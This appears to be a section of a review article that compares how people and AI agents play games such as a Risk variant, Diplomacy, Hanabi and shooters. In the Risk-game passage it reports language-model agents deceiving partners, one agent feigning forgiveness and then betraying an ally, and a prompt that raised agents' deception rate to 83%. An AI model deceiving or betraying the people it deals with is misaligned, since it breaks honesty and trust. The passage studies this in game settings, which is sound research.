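*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by putting people and agents in the same seat against opponents from the same pool. Its game is based on the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories. Ten of these form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement across the board. Each player has a secret goal of holding two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

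On each turn, a player adds troops to one territory and may then attack neighbouring ones. The player may also open one private negotiation of at most eight messages and place up to two troops on other players' territories. O'Neill and colleagues call these gifts of troops *support*. Players can promise support, share information or agree not to attack each other, but nothing forces them to keep a deal.

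In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted. It allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed it, Yellow claimed to forgive Blue, accepted Blue's support, and won by betraying Blue.

Forty students and staff from one university played 82 games, each against three agents. The researchers then reused the 82 starting positions with agents in all four seats, drawn from six models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. They use *reference agents* to mean the average result in the seat the person had held. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in that seat, which had the highest estimated strength of the six models.

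People won 41.5% of their games, the reference agents 22.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.6%. Four equally strong players would each win 25%. People clearly outperformed the reference agents (p = 0.0057), so differences in behaviour between those two groups may reflect skill. Comparing people with Gemini 3.1 Pro is closer to comparing players with equal scores (p = 0.86), although with so few games Gemini's true lead could be anywhere from about −12 to 18 percentage points. Games still differed in length, averaging 5.2 rounds with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the seat and 7.0 with a person.

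### What players agreed to

O'Neill and colleagues measured four aspects of play: negotiation, deal-making, reliability and relationships.

| Feature | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negotiation** | | | |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% or 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals made without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| **Deal-making** | | | |
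| Support promises given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Support promises received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements of all kinds, per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| **Reliability** | | | |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations in which the player deceived | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| **Relationships** | | | |
| Opponents approached, per game | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |
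| Separation of negotiation and attack | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The paper gives two figures for how often people closed deals, but both are well below the agents' rates. People also made more counteroffers than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference in counteroffers between people and the reference agents could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

The largest difference is in promises of support. People received almost six times as many as they gave, while both kinds of agent gave more than they received. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people despite giving nearly twice as much as it got, so a player can win this game without bargaining as hard as people did. O'Neill and colleagues note that training a model to be a helpful assistant may conflict with what a competitive game requires, which would fit the agents' generosity.

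Part of the difference may come from how players word their promises. GPT-5.2 extracted the agreements from the transcripts and was told to record support only when a player explicitly committed a number of troops. A phrase such as "I have your back" did not count. If people write more casually than agents do, this rule would undercount human promises.

The last row of the table is easy to misread. If A(j) is the number of times a player attacks opponent j, and N(j) the number of times the player opens a negotiation with j, then

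separation = 1 − Σ min(A(j), N(j)) / Σ max(A(j), N(j))

The sums run over the player's opponents. A player who attacks only Red and negotiates only with Blue has a separation of 1. But a player who attacks Red ten times and negotiates with Red once, ignoring everyone else, has a separation of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The measure depends on how often a player attacks and negotiates, and on whom they choose. People's lower value is consistent with the researchers' view that people turn more readily from partner to enemy than the reference agents do. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much like people in this respect.

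### Promises and deception

People kept a smaller share of their agreements than either kind of agent. The paper's abstract describes people as "significantly less reliable", but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.00062), not with the reference agents (p = 0.43).

Players also made different kinds of promises, some easier to keep than others. Suppose two players would each keep 90% of their promises of support and 60% of their promises to join an attack. A player who makes equal numbers of both keeps 75% overall, while one who promises only to join attacks keeps 60% and looks less trustworthy, even though they are equally reliable for each kind of promise. Comparing people and agents separately for each type of agreement would remove this problem.

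The researchers measured deception using the private reasons that agents write down with their actions. GPT-5.2 read each negotiation along with these reasons and judged whether the agent had lied, misled or hidden its intentions in bad faith. People recorded no such reasons, so the study gives no deception rate for them and can't show whether they deceive more or less than agents do.

The share of broken promises is also not a substitute for measuring deception, because a player can mislead a partner about their goals and still do exactly what they promised. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived in more negotiations than the reference agents did, yet kept more of its agreements.

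The study also reports only group averages. Forty people played between one and six games each, but the paper doesn't show how much they differed in how they bargained or kept promises.

### Agents told to bargain harder

O'Neill and colleagues then changed the reference agents' prompts, partly in response to these differences, and tested the agents on 162 starting positions, including the original 82.

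| Change | Win rate | p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to keep one partner throughout | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Told to propose deals in its own favour | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Told to seek support | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

Agents told to propose favourable deals accepted 51.5% of offers without a counteroffer, down from 68.5%. Those told to seek support received 0.56 promises of support per deal, up from 0.29. The deception prompt raised the deception rate from 21% to 83% and lowered the share of agreements kept from 70.6% to 62.2%.

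Because the researchers varied the prompts directly, this is better evidence than the comparison with people that negotiating style affects results. It is still not strong evidence for any one prompt. Testing three prompts requires a stricter threshold than p = 0.05, about 0.017 under the usual correction, and none of the three clearly passes it. All three were also compared with the same baseline, so an unlucky run by the unmodified agents would make every prompt look more effective than it is.

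The prompts did not make agents negotiate like people overall. The agents told to bargain harder still closed 95% of their negotiations and promised more support than before. All their opponents were language models, so the same tactics might fail against people.

### Cicero won without persuading

Researchers had already studied broken promises in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players play as European powers before the First World War. Players talk before submitting their orders and can break any agreement. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a program that combines a language model with strategic planning. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

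Those results didn't show whether Cicero won by talking or by planning. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. On average, a copy of Cicero won 20% of its games, and a person won at most 6%.

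In a separate test, seven copies of Cicero played one another, and three of them could send messages. Depending on the game, these three used ordinary language, exchanged only information about moves, or sent random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best form of communication added about 0.2 *supply centres*, the territories that count towards winning (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero therefore gained little from talking when it played against copies of itself. By contrast, O'Neill and colleagues designed their game to make negotiation matter more, and agents that could not negotiate won only about half as often.

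In the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked everyone to enter their planned moves before any discussion. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the listener had not planned the suggested move but then made it, and a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move but did not order it. A program translated the messages into moves so the researchers could compare them with the orders.

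| Speaker and listener | Suggestions that persuaded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Human players persuaded others about twice as often as Cicero did, although both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. But the players knew that some opponents were programs and became good at recognising them. They may have ignored Cicero's suggestions because it was a program, even when the suggestions were as persuasive as a person's.

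The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the commitments that the program marked as broken had actually been broken. If people's messages are harder to translate than Cicero's, errors could account for some of the difference between them. This definition also counts a commitment as broken when a player changes plans without telling anyone, even if they didn't mean to deceive.

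People judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. These suspicions are weak evidence of actual lying. People marked 45 of the 2,276 messages they sent each other as lies at the time of sending. The recipients suspected 162 of the 2,276 and were right about five, while choosing 162 at random would have caught about three.

Players admitted to lying more often to Cicero than to people, in 5.3% of the messages they sent to Cicero (273 of 5,151) and 2.0% of those they sent to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report the same lies as 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent.

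In *Cooperate to Compete*, people dealt only with agents, and they might have been more honest with one another. The evidence from Diplomacy is mixed. People lied more to Cicero than to other people, but they broke commitments to it slightly less often.

### One Hanabi average made of two numbers

Hanabi players share one score, so they have no reason to betray a partner. They build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can't see their own cards. A hint names a colour or a number and identifies every matching card in the partner's hand.

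Fukushima and colleagues compared pairs of people, pairs of AI agents, and mixed pairs of a person and an agent. Under strict scoring, a team that makes three failed plays gets zero, so

mean score = share of games not lost outright × mean score of those games

| Pair | Games | Not lost outright | Mean of those games | Mean of all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 425 | 79.5% | 23.3 | 18.5 |
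| Two AI agents | 4,900 | 74.0% | 14.5 | 10.7 |
| Person and AI agent | 2,040 | 42.6% | 16.9 | 7.2 |

Pairs of people survived 79.5% of their games and averaged 23.3 in those games, so their overall mean was 0.795 × 23.3 = 18.5. Mixed pairs had the lowest overall mean, but they scored higher than AI pairs in the games they survived. If they had survived as often as AI pairs, their mean would have been 0.74 × 16.9 = 12.5, above the AI pairs' 10.7.

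Differences in how much risk the players took help to explain this. In the AI pairs, 82% of plays were certain to succeed given the hints and the visible cards, compared with 35% of people's plays in mixed pairs. Cautious agents rarely fail but build their stacks slowly. A pair that gambles will fail more often, and the games it survives will be those in which more of its gambles succeeded. The 16.9 is therefore not evidence that mixed pairs would have scored well in the games they lost.

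The AI pairs' survival rate depends on which agents the researchers included. Every game that AI pairs lost outright involved one agent, called Flawed, which plays a card even when the card has only a 25% chance of fitting. Flawed took part in 1,300 of the 4,900 games, and its pairs lost 1,273 of them. Without Flawed, AI pairs would have averaged about 14.5, twice the mixed pairs' mean.

Flawed also lowers the AI pairs' average under partial scoring, which keeps the points from lost games. The AI pairs averaged 11.7, slightly below the mixed pairs' 12.1, but would have averaged about 14.5 without Flawed.

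### Who the Hanabi players were

The three groups of games came from different sources. The pairs of people played in February 2026 on hanab.live, a website whose community publishes its own system for interpreting hints. Fukushima and colleagues removed plays by known and suspected bots, which left 155 players, whom they expect to use conventions more than casual players do.

The people in the mixed pairs came from an experiment with 228 participants that Eger and colleagues published in 2017. Of these participants, 64% played no more than two games, and two made 53% of all the human plays. The AI pairs were simulations of seven agents that follow hand-written rules, and none of these agents was a partner in the 2017 experiment.

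Many hanab.live players had more practice and a shared system, and would probably have scored higher with any partner who knew that system. So the gap between 18.5 and 7.2 doesn't measure the effect of replacing a human partner with an AI.

Comparing the three AI partners in the 2017 experiment is fairer, because the software chose one at random for each game. Outer gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses hints to get the person to take a particular action. Full does the same, and also treats the person's hints as instructions.

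| AI partner | Lost outright | Mean of other games | Mean of all games | Person's failed plays per game | Agent's failed plays per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 26.2% | 16.4 | 12.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Full | 61.3% | 18.5 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Outer | 82.0% | 15.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The last two columns give the average number of failed plays per game. They show that games with Full and Outer ended badly for different reasons. With Outer, people made almost all the failed plays, while with Full, the agent made more than the person did.

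### Hints that mean more than they say

A *convention* is a shared rule for reading more into a hint than its literal content. Suppose the red stack has reached 1 and a hint tells a player that exactly one of their cards is red. If no other red cards are visible, nine remain: two each of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Only a 2 can be played next, so if the player knows only what the hint literally says, playing the card would fail with probability 7/9, or 78%. But if both partners take a hint about a single card to mean "play this", the player can play it safely.

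Fukushima and colleagues measure this difference as the *convention gap*. If pᵢ is the literal probability that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, then over N plays

convention gap = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ − (1/N) × Σ yᵢ

| Who played the card | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
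| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| AI agents with AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

By the literal measure, people took similar risks with all three AI partners. They failed far more often with Outer because its hints were a poor guide to what to play. Of the cards Outer pointed to, 43.5% were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. When a person played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with the other two. People seem to have treated hints as instructions, which suited Full and Intentional because they chose their hints to be used as instructions.

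The difference also appeared when the same people played with different partners. Of the 69 who played with both Full and Outer, 57 had a larger gap with Full. Of the 64 who played with both Intentional and Outer, 58 had a larger gap with Intentional. The partner in each game was assigned at random, so this is good evidence that the partner's hints caused the difference.

Pairs on hanab.live seem to have shared further conventions, because they often succeeded when they played cards that no hint had pointed to. By the literal measure, 68.5% of these plays should have failed, but only 22.3% did. When people played such cards with AI partners, they failed even more often than predicted (84.3% against 72.2%). They may have been relying on a signal that the agents weren't sending, although such cards made up only 5% of their plays.

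A positive gap can appear without a shared convention if one partner prefers to point to playable cards and the other plays whatever the hint points to. A pair of programs built that way had a gap of 15.5 points. A larger gap also doesn't necessarily mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of 16.9 points but failed 15.4% of the time, whereas Intentional almost never played a card that could fail.

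The near-zero gap between AI agents is also specific to those games' simple agents. Fukushima and colleagues tested five levels of agents trained by *off-belief learning*. First-level agents interpret a partner's past actions almost as if they were random, so they take little from a hint beyond its literal content. Agents at each higher level interpret a partner's actions as those of an agent one level below. In pairs of identical agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth, and the mean score rose from 21.1 to 24.2. Fifth-level agents took more literal risk than first-level ones (24.1% against 7.8%) but failed less often (2.4% against 6.3%).

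## Shooting and navigation games: whether measured features match what observers notice

Researchers chose most of the features measured in the studies described so far, from fight-flight ratios to broken promises, but people who watch or play a game may judge a player by other things. Several studies of shooting and navigation games include both measurements and human judgements, so we can check whether the two agree. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) notes that human judging takes a lot of time, while measures designed for one game, such as collision counts, miss fine details of what makes movement look human.

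### Telling a person from an agent

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to movement in what appears to be the video game Bleeding Edge, with the combat removed. Players start on an island, jump to the main map and run to one of 16 goals. The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as its position and the direction of the goal, and the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image.

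Sixty employees watched pairs of clips side by side and chose the one more likely to show a person. The half who compared people with the hybrid agent were right 84% of the time, and the half who compared people with the symbolic agent were right 77% of the time. Both agents reliably reached the goal, but that was not enough to make them look human.

Each judge also saw four pairs that showed a hybrid agent next to a symbolic one. The judges who had seen the hybrid agent next to people chose it as more human-like 78% of the time, and the other judges chose it 62% of the time (p = 0.013). Devlin and colleagues suggest that judgements of human likeness depend on what else the judge has seen. The hybrid agent was slightly easier to tell from a person than the symbolic agent was, although judges found it more human-like in direct comparisons.

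The researchers then trained six kinds of neural network to tell people from agents. On the 12 pairs of clips that showed a person and an agent, the two best networks, which used only the player's position, matched the majority judgment 85% of the time. But the majority of judges were right about all 12 pairs, so any network that could identify the person would match their judgment, whatever information it used.

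The eight pairs that showed two agents are a better test, because the networks' answers can only be compared with the judges' opinion. Agreement with the judges on these pairs ranged from 22.5% to 52.5%, and guessing would give 50%. The networks had learned to tell people from agents, but not what makes one agent look more human than another.

### Correcting what looked wrong

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) watched the same two agents and noticed that the agents turned suddenly or swung the camera wildly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved too slowly. The researchers trained a third agent with a penalty for each of these faults and a wider choice of turning angles. All three agents learned to reach the goal in about 12 seconds, so any difference in how human they looked did not come from skill.

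Judges recruited online each compared one agent with people in six pairs of clips. They also rated their uncertainty from 1 (extremely certain) to 5:

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | Median uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 1.92 |
| Trained with penalties | 92 | 50% | 2.17 |

Milani and colleagues conclude that the new agent passes the test because the judges' median accuracy was no better than chance. But a median of scores out of six is a coarse measure. If every judge had a 55% chance of being right about each pair, the median would most likely still be three out of six. The result rules out easy detection but not a slight difference, and it depends on only six pairs, since every judge saw the same ones.

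Camera turns, collisions and speed are easy to measure, so this experiment is good evidence that observers respond to measurable features. It doesn't show which features mattered, because the new agent differed from the hybrid agent in all three penalties and in its turning angles.

In 395 written explanations of their choices, the judges most often mentioned how smooth the movement was, whether the player seemed to have a goal, and whether the player responded to the surroundings, for example by staying on a path. They gave much the same mix of reasons for the hybrid agent, which they could tell from a human, as for the new agent, which they could not. A judge who calls one clip smoother may therefore be describing an expectation about people rather than a real difference between the clips.

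Less accurate judges more often cited smooth movement as a sign of a machine, while more accurate judges more often cited it as a sign of a person. Milani and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes about what AI can do. Associating smoothness with people worked for the older agents, which were jerky, but it would mislead judges about a machine that moves more smoothly than people. Judges were much less accurate about the new agent than about the symbolic one, but no more uncertain. Familiarity with games did not predict accuracy.

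Part of the problem was that the question asked which player moved "more like a human would in the real world". One judge pointed out that a real person would be badly hurt by such a long jump. Another thought bumping into a wall was human, because players get distracted. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about how people control a game character, 2 were about how people move in real life, and the other 40 could have been about either.

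### Counter-Strike players seen from above

*Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (Durst, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports both measured distributions and human rankings for the same bots. The researchers trained and tested one of these bots, MLMove, on 123 hours of professional play. A neural network decides where each character moves, and hand-written rules control aiming and shooting. In the version of the game they studied, up to three defenders guard a bomb for 40 seconds while up to four attackers try to defuse it.

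The researchers compared MLMove with GameBot, which came with the game, and RuleMove, a bot that a skilled player on their team had spent several months scripting. Each bot played against itself from the starting positions of 1,430 professional rounds. The researchers then compared the bots with the professionals using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much one distribution has to shift to match another.

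Fifteen people watched clips of eight rounds from above and ranked the players by how well they moved as a human would. The evaluators ranged from novices to experts, and nine had reached one of the game's top two ranks. They put the real professionals first, followed by the three bots in the order of the last row:

| | MLMove | RuleMove | GameBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people: positions on the map | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
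| Distance from people: where players made kills | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| Distance from people: survival time | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Distance from people: shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Evaluators' ranking of the bots | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

Both measures of position rank the bots in the same order as the evaluators did. Survival time ranks GameBot as closest to people, although evaluators found it the least human. Shots per kill ranks MLMove where the evaluators did but reverses the order of the other two bots.

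Durst and colleagues say that their measures correlate with the human assessments. Three bots are too few to establish this, because an unrelated measure would match the evaluators' ranking by chance one time in six. The two measures that matched also overlap, because players make kills in the places where they spend their time.

Survival time, like a score, does not show how someone played. One player may last 20 seconds by holding a good corner and another by wandering about unnoticed. The evaluators could see that difference, but only the measurements showed how survival times were distributed over 1,430 rounds. Too many MLMove players stayed alive for the full 40 seconds, which the researchers trace to cautious play in the training data.

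Expert evaluators noticed other faults in MLMove, whose players sometimes rechecked areas they had already cleared or jittered forwards and backwards. A distribution of positions barely shows either habit. For example, a player who searches three rooms in order, spending ten seconds in each, has the same distribution across the rooms as one who keeps returning to the first two but still spends a total of ten seconds in each room.

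Some of the researchers' other measures come closer to what an expert looks for. They used players' names for parts of the map to define tactics, such as attacking from two directions at once, and counted the rounds in which each occurred. MLMove's counts of these two-direction attacks typically differed from the professionals' by 27%, compared with 55% for RuleMove and 58% for GameBot.

Durst and colleagues also had experts play with and against the bots. The experts again found GameBot the least human-like, but the researchers call this test inconclusive because participants were too absorbed in the game to judge how others moved.

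### Close on most features, but too fast

Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, combined distributions of behaviour, maps of where players spent their time, and a questionnaire. They built a two-against-two shooter modelled on Valorant, in which one team tries to plant a bomb and the other defends the site. They recorded 48.6 hours of play by 28 people and trained six neural networks, A to F, to imitate it. The networks range from about 0.6 million to 36 million parameters.

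For features such as speed, shots and kills, the researchers compared people's distribution P with a bot's distribution Q using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over all possible values of the feature. With natural logarithms, the result is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 (about 0.69) for distributions that don't overlap.

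Network D was closest to people on more features than any other network. In attack, its divergence from people was 0.002 for kills per round and 0.008 for shots, but 0.545 for average speed. In defence, the figure for speed was 0.616. Like most of the networks, it moved faster than people do.

These figures don't show how much faster a bot moves than people do. If every person averaged 3.0 metres per second, a bot that always averaged 3.1 and a bot that always averaged 6.0 would both have a divergence of 0.69 from people, but their earth mover's distances would be 0.1 and 3.0. An observer would almost certainly notice the second bot's speed but might not notice the first's.

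The researchers did use the earth mover's distance for the maps. Network D's map was closest to people's in defence, but B's was closest in attack. They tested only D in the questionnaire, in which 20 experienced players watched 16 clips of people and 16 of bots, each 15 seconds long:

| Answer | Clips of people | Clips of bots |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely human, or pretty sure | 60% | 30% |
| Don't know | 15% | 16% |
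| Definitely a bot, or pretty sure | 25% | 54% |

In the study by Justesen and colleagues, participants called real people human twice as often as they called bots human. The two rates would have been about the same if the bots had been indistinguishable from people. Justesen and colleagues emphasise how often participants took a bot for a person, but participants also took a quarter of the real people for bots, so one viewer's verdict on one clip is weak evidence.

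The questionnaire covered only one network, D, so it can't show whether bots whose measured play is closer to people's also look more human. In attack, network B's divergence for speed was only 0.050, so including it could have shown whether viewers care more about speed or about the features on which D was closer.

### Opponents that people played against

In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), 15 people judged agents by playing against them. Two teams of two compete to hold a zone on the map for a total of eight seconds. Each participant faced three kinds of agent:

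- **Scripted:** Hand-written rules tell the agent what to do in a fixed order of priority, starting with retreating when its health is low.
- **Plain reinforcement learning:** One neural network learned the whole game by trial and error.
- **Combined:** About twice a second, the language model Gemma 3 27B picks one of four skills for each teammate: moving to the zone, fighting, defending the zone or retreating. Separate networks trained by reinforcement learning carry out the skills.

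Each kind of agent played 90 games against human teams. Afterwards, participants chose the agents that seemed most like competent human players. The last column comes from separate games between the agents.

| Agent | Games won against people | Chosen as most human-like | Kills per death against other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 25.6% | 60% (9 people) | 0.90 |
| Scripted | 13.3% | 6.7% (1 person) | 0.41 |
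| Plain reinforcement learning | 1.1% | 33.3% (5 people) | 2.07 |

The stronger agent did not seem more human to participants. The scripted agent won 12 games against people and the plain reinforcement-learning agent won one, yet five participants chose the reinforcement-learning agent as more humanlike and only one chose the scripted agent. With only six people, this could be luck. If each had picked between the two at random, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time.

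The evidence that people preferred the combined agent overall is somewhat stronger. Hösch and colleagues report p = 0.027, although a standard chi-square test on counts of 9, 5 and 1 gives about 0.04. Even the combined agent averaged 2.8 out of 5 for human likeness, below the neutral rating of 3. The researchers suggest that people who know they are facing programs may expect less of them. The study included no human opponents for comparison.

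Participants found the plain reinforcement-learning agent as challenging as the combined agent, though the plain agent won only one game in 90. It fought well and stayed at a distance, but it seldom tried to take the zone. Participants may have been judging the fights, which the win rate doesn't measure.

One of the researchers' measures fits what participants said about the combined agent. They calculated the *entropy* of its changes from one skill to another:

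H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each kind of change. The entropy was 3.19 bits for the combined agent, about as varied as choosing evenly among nine kinds of change, and 2.47 bits for the scripted one, about as varied as choosing evenly among five or six. Several participants said the combined agent adapted or had no obvious pattern. But entropy also rises when an agent switches skills for no good reason, and Hösch and colleagues list premature switching among the combined agent's possible weaknesses. The plain reinforcement-learning agent has no separate skills, so this measure can't explain why five people chose it.

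Participants often read the same behaviour in opposite ways. One said the combined agent's random jumping made it seem human, while another said its erratic jumping made it seem like AI. Some thought collecting health packs seemed human when the combined agent did it but mechanical when the scripted agent did. In games between agents, the combined agent collected more packs per game than the scripted agent (0.57 against 0.35), so collecting them too often does not explain why the scripted agent seemed mechanical.

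One participant noticed that the scripted agents all went to recover "at the same health percentage". Measuring how much a player's health varies from one retreat to the next could capture this, but the study did not report that feature. A fixed retreat threshold would make the variation small, even if the agent's average health at retreat matched a person's.

### The case for observers and the case for measurements

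A list of measurements chosen in advance can miss habits that observers notice. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to tell people from bots in a tactical war game, using both numerical features and maps of the play. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method that used only numerical features. A score of 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. The two methods also learn in different ways, so the extra data may not account for the whole improvement. A network may also use differences that people would not see, so a bot that is easy to detect could still look human.

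The argument against relying on observers is that they usually see one player for only a few seconds. Clips of the symbolic agent in *Navigates Like Me* averaged 8.3 seconds, and half of the Counter-Strike clips lasted 17 seconds or less. Świechowski and Ślęzak also cite a finding that judges assess bots more accurately when they watch a character from outside than from its first-person view.

Short clips also can't show how much players differ from one another. If 100 bots all perfectly copied the same ordinary person, they could pass a test that compares one bot with one person at a time, even though the bots would barely differ from each other. Such a test can also include few people. Devlin and colleagues' test clips showed only three human players.

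Measuring features separately for each player would reveal this variation, but Durst and colleagues and Justesen and colleagues pooled their data. Each study also used a single network to control every player on both teams.

Researchers could measure features in the same clips that judges watch, then test which features predict the judges' answers. Showing several clips of each player would let judges notice a fixed habit. To find out whether the reasons judges give are the ones that influence them, researchers could change one thing in a recording of a human player, such as how smoothly the camera turns, and see whether judges still think the player is human.
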